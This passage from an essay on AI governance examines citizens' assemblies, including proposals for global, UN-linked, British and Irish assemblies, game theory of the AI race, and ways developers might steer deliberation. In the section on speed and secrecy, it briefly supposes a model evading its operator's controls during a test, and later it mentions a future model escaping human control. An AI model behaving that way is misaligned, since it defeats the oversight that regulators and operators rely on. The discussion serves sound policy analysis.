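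The researchers found no reliable difference between the six models. This is mildly reassuring about any one company's bias, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect a small difference. Comparing the models also cannot reveal a bias that all the developers share, such as a tendency to make regulation sound impractical.

For the chatbot questions, Hewitt and colleagues used the results of Meta's own Community Forum as the benchmark for what people think after fair deliberation. If the forum's questions or briefing favoured developers, a model with the same slant would look unbiased. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into any briefing, and that a model's influence would be especially worrying if it departed from the polls in ways that benefited the model's maker.

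Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. An AI assistant writes a new answer to each question, so nobody can check all its answers in advance. Outsiders can check a briefing because it is fixed before the meeting, and they did so for the forum on AI agents that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran on an AI-assisted platform.

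### What lotteries could still test

The experiments on legitimacy concerned elected governments, and none tested how people react when a company ignores its own panel. People might mind less, because they expect less of a company, or more, because they cannot vote it out.

It is harder to test whether advice changes decisions, because nobody can pick cabinets at random and order them to heed an assembly. But an authority that makes many small decisions could randomly choose which ones to send to citizens. Suppose an education ministry has to rule on 40 AI products for schools. Officials write down a provisional ruling on each, then randomly select 20 for a citizens' panel to consider. If they later change eight of those 20 rulings and only two of the other 20, the panel probably made a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 15. An AI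 company could do the same with proposed changes to its chatbot's rules.

This would not work for the largest decisions. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and few governments could stop them. Each of these decisions is nearly unique, so evidence about public influence on it will have to come from documents and testimony.

### Design choices the experiments support

If the Flemish results are a guide, an authority should probably not hold an assembly if it expects to reject most of the recommendations. Before writing the question, it should work out what it could realistically adopt. It should then publish a list of the matters that are open before the members meet, so that the public can see whether it has opened only trivial ones. Afterwards, its publicity should focus on what it did with each recommendation, because describing the quality of the process seems to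 persuade few people.

The Kirklees study gives some support to using AI late in the process, to check whether a proposal is practical or already law. Members should write down their own concerns before anyone consults the AI. In an assembly on AI, people should also write the summaries, because a slant would be hardest to spot there and the German respondents liked AI least for that task. Organisers who use an AI assistant anyway should say so in the invitation and set a quota for attitudes to AI, so that the panel still includes people who are put off by its use.

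Organisers can also run experiments inside their own assemblies. With a hundred members at about 12 tables, they could randomly assign four tables an AI assistant from one developer, four an assistant from a rival developer, and four no assistant. They could then record which policy options each table considers before the full assembly meets. If only the tables without AI discuss a halt to AI training, the members can learn this while they still have time to call another witness.

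## Designs for limiting developers' influence

No AI company has let the public decide how fast it builds its next model, and the public authorities that convened panels on AI did not ask the panels about this either. Four current proposals would put such questions to people other than the developers: a global assembly on the pace of AI, a "citizens' track" attached to United Nations talks, a permanent British assembly and an Irish one. As of early December 2026, none seemed to have the official commitment it needs.

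### The four proposals

The most ambitious proposal is for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published on 23 September 2026. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had called for slower AI development. Altman and Musk had agreed with him, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still cannot slow down, because each fears that a rival will not.

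Landemore (2023) argued in *Fortune* for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI. Early in 2024, she wrote that there were plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September. The 2026 proposal appears to have no convener, budget or date.

In August, a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a quicker way to begin. Chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and within months AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution". People would test and correct the draft in live online discussions. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would then feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. Landemore starts with chatbots because ChatGPT and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month. This means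 the process would begin on the developers' own platforms, although the September proposal with Tang requires independence from them. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process they start.

The Citizens' Track is a campaign to connect many local discussions to international talks. In its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), the campaign asks the leaders of those talks to create "docking points", places in an official process where delegates hear and consider the results of public deliberation held elsewhere. For example, if parents in Kampala and Glasgow held local assemblies on AI tutors using the same briefing, a docking point might be a session where delegates receive both reports and have to answer them. Without one, the reports may reach only people who already follow the campaign.

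Davies and colleagues name two official processes that the Citizens' Track on AI could link to: the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Davies records in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* that campaigners met at the UN's Geneva offices in July 2026 to plan the next steps. The track's website lists September workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies, and recommendations for the next Dialogue. Connected by Data, which ran the 2023 British panel, is the track's interim secretariat. Neither the UN nor the summit's Swiss hosts appear to have promised a link to the track.

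Developers can be heard without such a campaign. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that Altman was due to brief the Security Council in September. António Guterres is also stepping down as UN secretary-general after ten years, and the campaigners will have to win over his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call this a critical moment for global AI governance.

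The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents a report urging the UK government to set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The participants were not chosen by lot, so the report shows support among some informed people rather than the British public as a whole. A separate Ada Lovelace Institute survey, which the university cites, found that 60% of UK adults did not feel they had meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The government does not appear to have accepted the proposal.

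Ireland has come closest to acting, because there the request for a citizens' assembly comes from parliament. An assembly was one of 85 recommendations in the first interim report of the joint committee on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation on 9 June 2026, and its vice-chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, told the government that it "must" establish one (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

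The government chose a different body first. In October the prime minister planned a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The next day, Brennan (2026), in *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, described a dispute over the parliamentary committee's third report. Geoghegan, a member of a governing party, was still proposing the assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). This suggests that the government had not agreed to it.

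### Why rivals might need a witness

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts the others will go after the hare.

In the AI version, the stag is development slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Suppose two countries each value the outcomes as follows.

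| | The rival paces itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country paces itself | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If each country is 60% confident that the other will hold back, both will race, although both would be better off if neither did.

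More players make the problem worse. Suppose a company with the same payoffs needs all five of its rivals to hold back, and is 90% sure of each. If the rivals choose independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the company races. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance is 77%, and it holds back. Fairly small gains in trust can therefore change the company's decision, which is why Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that every party believes.

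All this depends on the 3 in the table. If a country values winning alone at 5 instead, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows how the same weapons can involve both games. Building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, because the first country to get them can take something from its rival. But using them can be a stag hunt, because two countries that could destroy each other both prefer peace. Training a more capable model might likewise be a prisoner's dilemma even if everyone prefers not to release a dangerous one.

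Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to disagree. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A government that believes this would need to be convinced that the danger is real before a witness could reassure it about China.

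When reassurance cannot produce cooperation, penalties can help. *Who's Driving?* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on advanced AI, finds that cooperation can become the best choice for everyone with credible verification, graduated sanctions and controls on entry. In the example, a penalty of 2 for racing while the rival holds back would bring the payoff from 5 back down to 3, but a citizens' assembly cannot impose that penalty.

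The assembly's members also cannot inspect a training run, but they could decide what the inspectors should look for and question them in public. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators will not reassure a rival government if a company hires them and they judge it against its own risk thresholds. An assembly that set the thresholds might be more reassuring, but only if the US and Chinese governments both trusted it, and nobody has tested whether they would.

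### A hundred seats for the world

Whether those governments would trust a global assembly depends partly on who sits in it. If 100 seats were allotted by population, as in a 2021 global assembly on the climate crisis, each would represent about 83 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people.

| | Population (millions) | Share of the world | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,480 | 17.8% | 18 |
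| China | 1,410 | 17.0% | 17 |
| United States | 350 | 4.2% | 4 |
| Nigeria | 240 | 2.9% | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Ireland | 5 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 4,745 | 57.2% | 57 |

The best argument for giving every adult in the world an equal chance of selection is that it treats an Indian farmer and a Californian engineer as equals. People in India and Nigeria will live with advanced AI too, but they currently have almost no say in how companies develop it. If each country had one seat instead, an Irish adult would be nearly 300 times as likely to be selected as an Indian adult.

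But four people cannot represent the range of opinion in the United States. If Americans were evenly split on whether to slow AI development, all four would be on the same side about one time in eight. A meeting with 1,000 seats would include 42 Americans, enough for a reasonable spread of age, party and education, but it would have to take place mostly online.

Filling China's 17 seats is harder. An independent organiser could not draw names and interview volunteers there without the government's permission, and members might reasonably fear the consequences of criticising national policy. The US government would not regard the members as independent if the Chinese authorities supervised their selection. The organisers could instead recruit Chinese people living abroad, but the Chinese government could dismiss them as unrepresentative. Either approach would make the assembly less useful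 as an independent source for these two governments, which most need one.

The voting rule also matters more than it would in a national assembly, because whoever sets it would decide whether the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have a joint veto. The two countries would have 21 seats between them. DemocracyNext suggests requiring 75% to 80% support for a recommendation. At 75%, the other 79 members could recommend a halt to training even if every American and Chinese member opposed it, but at 80%, those 21 members could block it.

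If seats are allotted by population, a country's share of them bears little relation to its leverage over the companies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, but Taiwan and the Netherlands together would be entitled to about half a seat. India could threaten to keep a company out of a very large market, but its government would make that decision, not the 18 Indian citizens in the assembly. A global assembly would therefore need to address each recommendation to someone who can carry it out: the American government on training, India on access to its market, and Taiwan on chips.

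Landemore argues that countries and companies that refused to take part would face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. This threat might work against a small country but is much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips that such arrangements would share out.

### Where developers can keep control

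Even when developers don't run an assembly, they can control it through the question it is asked, the information and funding it receives, the scenarios it is offered, or the lack of any duty to respond to it. Each of these has a possible safeguard, but there is little evidence for most of the safeguards.

| What developers may control | Possible safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
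| The question | Citizens chosen by lot set the agenda | Belgium shows that it is practicable, but nobody has tested it against developers' influence |
| The information | Members call their own witnesses from a list that includes developers' critics | Indirect: observers found that the choice of experts narrows discussion |
| The funding | Money paid in advance that no developer can withdraw | None from assemblies; medical research suggests that the source of money matters |
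| The range of scenarios | Opponents of advanced AI write some of them, and members can add more | None |
| The duty to respond | A promise, before the first meeting, to vote publicly on each recommendation | None for a compulsory vote; a duty to reply was not enough in Scotland |

In Belgium's German-speaking community, parliament has shared control of the agenda with citizens since 2019. A permanent council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, chooses the subjects of new assemblies, the first of which was care work. This keeps a minister or company from picking only convenient questions, but the members may not choose the most important ones. The Lausanne assembly, for example, was free to discuss the loss of control over AI and left it out. An agenda council on AI would therefore first need to hear what a government could do about each subject.

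The Irish proposal shows how easily an assembly's question can change. The first version proposed an assembly on "AI policy and ethics". By June, its task was to consider how the country should deal with a transformation that the committee expected to reach every sector of the economy. That wording takes the transformation as given. In November, the task was to consider the technology's trade-offs, which at least lets members decide that some uses are not worth their drawbacks.

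Information is harder to protect from developers' influence, because they know things that nobody else does. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that when the firms that build AI also have the knowledge needed to oversee it, they set the terms of their own regulation. Evaluators with inside access could narrow this gap in knowledge if the assembly, rather than the company, chose them. Landemore's chatbot consultation would widen it, since the developers' models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She acknowledges the risk, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent. Having several models debate would leave a record of their disagreements but, as she says, a few companies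 would still control them all.

Developers also have the most money to spend. Landemore asks Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to pay for consultations on a scale that matches their reach. No study has compared developer-funded assemblies with assemblies funded by others. In medicine, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a body that would pay existing assemblies to take up AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, could examine AI's environmental impact. If several governments and foundations committed money to such a body five years in advance, no single funder could punish an unwelcome report. Public money alone is not enough, as the Danish Board of Technology learned when politicians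 lost interest in it.

Organizers need to take as much care over the scenarios as over the witnesses, because once institutions begin to act on one vision, the alternatives look unrealistic. Landemore complains that *AI 2027* treats the public as people whom elites must protect, and that *Europe 2031*, a similar scenario about European decline, treats them as an audience for a plan made elsewhere. She would ask the world, "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" The words "if anything" leave room for a future without advanced AI. An assembly should see at least one scenario of such a future, written by people who want it and as detailed as the other scenarios. Researchers could test whether including it matters by randomly giving half the discussion tables a set of scenarios without it.

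Organisers recommend a duty to respond more often than any other safeguard. In Scotland, even a legal duty to respond did not lead to any demonstrable change in a decision, and companies have no such duty. Tang proposes "engagement contracts" with real deadlines, named officers and money held in escrow. Under such a contract, a developer might deposit $50 million before a panel meets and lose it if it failed to publish a reasoned decision on every recommendation within 90 days. The developer could still reject every recommendation and get its money back, as long as it gave its reasons on time. If the panel is meant to make a decision itself, the contract would have to say so in advance. *Democratic AI is Possible* offers a framework for evaluating such processes, which outsiders could use to compare how much control over a decision each company gives up.

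### Would everyone else have to defer blindly?

If a global assembly cleared all these hurdles and recommended a halt, Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, would ask why anyone who had not taken part should accept the recommendation. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving such a group the power to decide requires everyone else to defer to it blindly.

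Her argument starts from the fact that assembly members learn and change their minds, which is what advocates like best about assemblies. The lottery makes members resemble the public at the start, but by the end they know more and may think differently, so their conclusions are no longer a reliable guide to what the rest of the public thinks. Citizens who follow a party can choose one that shares their values and can vote it out, but they can neither choose nor remove an assembly's members.

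Suppose 100 members are evenly split at first on whether to halt AI training, and finish 80 to 20 in favour. At least 30 of the 50 who opposed a halt must have changed their minds. An outsider who opposes a halt can see that most members who shared her view gave it up, but she hasn't heard the arguments, so she can't tell whether she would have done the same. The vote therefore gives her a reason to reconsider the question, but not to give up her own judgement.

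Advocates of assemblies can reply that the members' reasoning can be shared with the public. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends that the media show the members' "deliberative journey", so that viewers can watch people like themselves learn and reach conclusions they did not expect. The best assemblies also collect comments from outsiders and pass them to the members. Media coverage would help people who follow it, but even in Ireland many voters had not heard of a prominent assembly.

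Another reply is that people already defer to others on AI. Nearly everyone lives with decisions by company boards that they did not elect and whose meetings they cannot watch. The comparison is fair if the alternative to an assembly is leaving decisions to the companies, but less persuasive if the alternative is an elected parliament, which is what Lafont has in mind.

Lafont thinks mini-publics can alert the public, challenge a government and start a wider debate, as long as they do not replace that debate. Ireland's constitutional assemblies come close to this, because voters had the last word on same-sex marriage and abortion. A global assembly has no worldwide referendum to report to, so the objection applies most strongly to it. The four proposals would mostly produce non-binding advice. But the more Landemore and Tang's assembly succeeded in setting the pace of AI development, the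 more 8.3 billion people would be expected to accept the judgement of 100.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation and neglects the lasting publics through which people shape collective behaviour. Parties, unions and churches, unlike most assemblies, will still exist if a company breaks its promise a year later.

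### Speed and secrecy

DemocracyNext's guide allows about four months to prepare an assembly, during which AI companies may release several models. DemocracyNext also notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that norms tend to settle before public debate catches up.

Assemblies can move faster than this suggests. Taiwan's met for one afternoon, and Tang reports that an AI system synthesised the members' proposals the same day. A permanent assembly, like the one proposed for Britain, would not need to recruit from scratch each time. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests several citizens' juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economy, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. However, members who have only one afternoon depend heavily on whoever wrote the proposals in front of them.

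A better reply is that assemblies should leave urgent work to others. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that experts diagnose technical incidents and officials respond to emergencies. Citizens would decide beforehand what society values, how much risk it will accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, they would judge whether officials kept within those limits.

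An assembly might decide in January that if a model evades its operator's controls during a test, regulators may suspend its training for 60 days without further approval. If that happens in June, regulators can act the same afternoon, and the assembly reviews their actions in September. The weakness of this design is that the assembly has to foresee the kind of emergency. The organisers of Anthropic's public constitution dropped a statement about AI reporting crimes, and the issue soon came under debate. Emergency rules for AI should therefore expire after about a year unless an assembly renews them.

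Xiyue's division of labour also answers part of the objection that the key facts are secret. Citizens can decide how much risk of a serious accident is acceptable without seeing a model's code, but they need to know roughly how large the risk is, and a developer may say that it has evidence of safety but cannot show it. Ordinary people can sometimes see secret material. American grand jurors, for example, hear criminal evidence behind closed doors and must keep it confidential. A similar arrangement might work for a national assembly on AI, but an American company would not show its security weaknesses to a global assembly with 17 members from China.

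The assembly could instead adopt a rule that evidence does not count in a company's favour if the company withholds it from both the members and their chosen evaluators. This would place the burden of proof on the company without forcing it to disclose confidential information. No assembly seems to have tried this.

### Why a government would listen

Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown, so it could presumably also ignore four Americans in a global assembly.

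Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what the public thinks of different proposals. A legislator can't work out what to do from "AI is moving too fast", whereas an assembly can recommend a particular test before training and a particular penalty for skipping it. But cost, existing practice and official support seem to matter more than precision. Even the climate assemblies with the poorest results were set up within the countries they advised, so a global assembly that no government asked for would start at a greater disadvantage.

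Landemore models her proposed constitution on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She concedes that many of its signatories violate it every day. The comparison has two further problems. Governments created the Declaration, with 48 voting for it in 1948 and none against, whereas citizens and chatbots would write her constitution. The main treaties based on the Declaration also did not come into force until 1976. Landemore wants to begin with a fast online consultation because she thinks the world may not have even a few years to act, so a norm that takes decades to gain influence could come too late.

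A global constitution written by an assembly might still have a modest use, even without the agreement of the United States. Two dozen middle-sized countries that already want common safety rules could adopt the assembly's text without arguing for a year over whose draft to use.

### A new elite?

Citizens' assemblies have their own professionals, who propose, run and study them and train others to do the same. The supporters of the Citizens' Track include Missions Publiques, which organised both EU-related panels that Petit and Oleart accused of citizenwashing. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 grants programme. The Edinburgh report recommends long-term funding for AI infrastructure, and the university hosts Britain's national supercomputer. None of this is improper, but a sceptic may fairly ask whether power would pass from one small group of well-connected people to another.

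A developer profits if the public accepts its technology, while an organiser profits from winning the next commission. An organiser therefore has a strong reason not to upset a developer that hires it, but little reason to favour developers when it works for a critical parliament. The obvious remedy is for one body to pay, another to run the meetings, and a third, which never bids for such work, to watch every session and publish what it sees. Petit and Oleart's research shows that independent observers can catch organisers steering a discussion, but it gives no reason to think that organisers stop when they know someone is watching.

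### Assemblies among other kinds of power

Even a perfectly fair assembly can only advise unless a law gives it more power. Other institutions can force a company to do things.

| | What it can force | Who can start it | Main limit in dealing with AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Usually nothing | A commissioning body | It depends on others to act, then disbands |
| Election | A change of government | Voters, on a fixed date | AI competes with every other issue, and foreigners have no vote |
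| Legislation | Disclosure, fines and bans | A parliamentary majority | Companies lobby, and may be outside the country |
| Union | Terms of employment | Organised workers | It speaks for its members, not for everyone affected |
| Litigation | Damages and court orders | Someone with a legal claim | It depends on existing law and often follows the harm |

Strikes and lawsuits have won concessions on AI that no citizens' panel has matched. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters obtained a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But both cases protected people with a particular trade or property right. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control may have no employer to strike against and no injury to sue over.

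Laws can go further. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. But a legislature may hesitate to use such powers if the economy depends on the companies. The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026) reports that music industry witnesses told an Irish parliamentary committee in November that people abroad see the country as soft on AI regulation because it relies on technology firms. The remarks, which Geoghegan called "fairly charged", give the witnesses' view of Ireland's reputation and do not prove how ministers decide. An assembly's members would not need the companies' investment to keep their seats, although some might work for one of the companies.

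Unions would be useful witnesses in an Irish assembly because they know how employers introduce new systems, but they have their own view of which futures deserve attention. The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Irish Congress of Trade Unions planned to tell politicians in October that workers should have a central role as AI changes their workplaces. The Congress also warned that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine efforts to improve the quality of work. The assembly should also hear from unemployed and self-employed people.

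If such an assembly recommended that employers negotiate before using AI to replace staff, unions could demand this in their next pay talks without waiting for a minister to act. Opposition parties could introduce it as a bill and make the government vote on it. A rule on training the most capable models would be much harder to win this way, because the companies that train them are mostly in the United States and China, where Irish voters, unions and judges have very little power.
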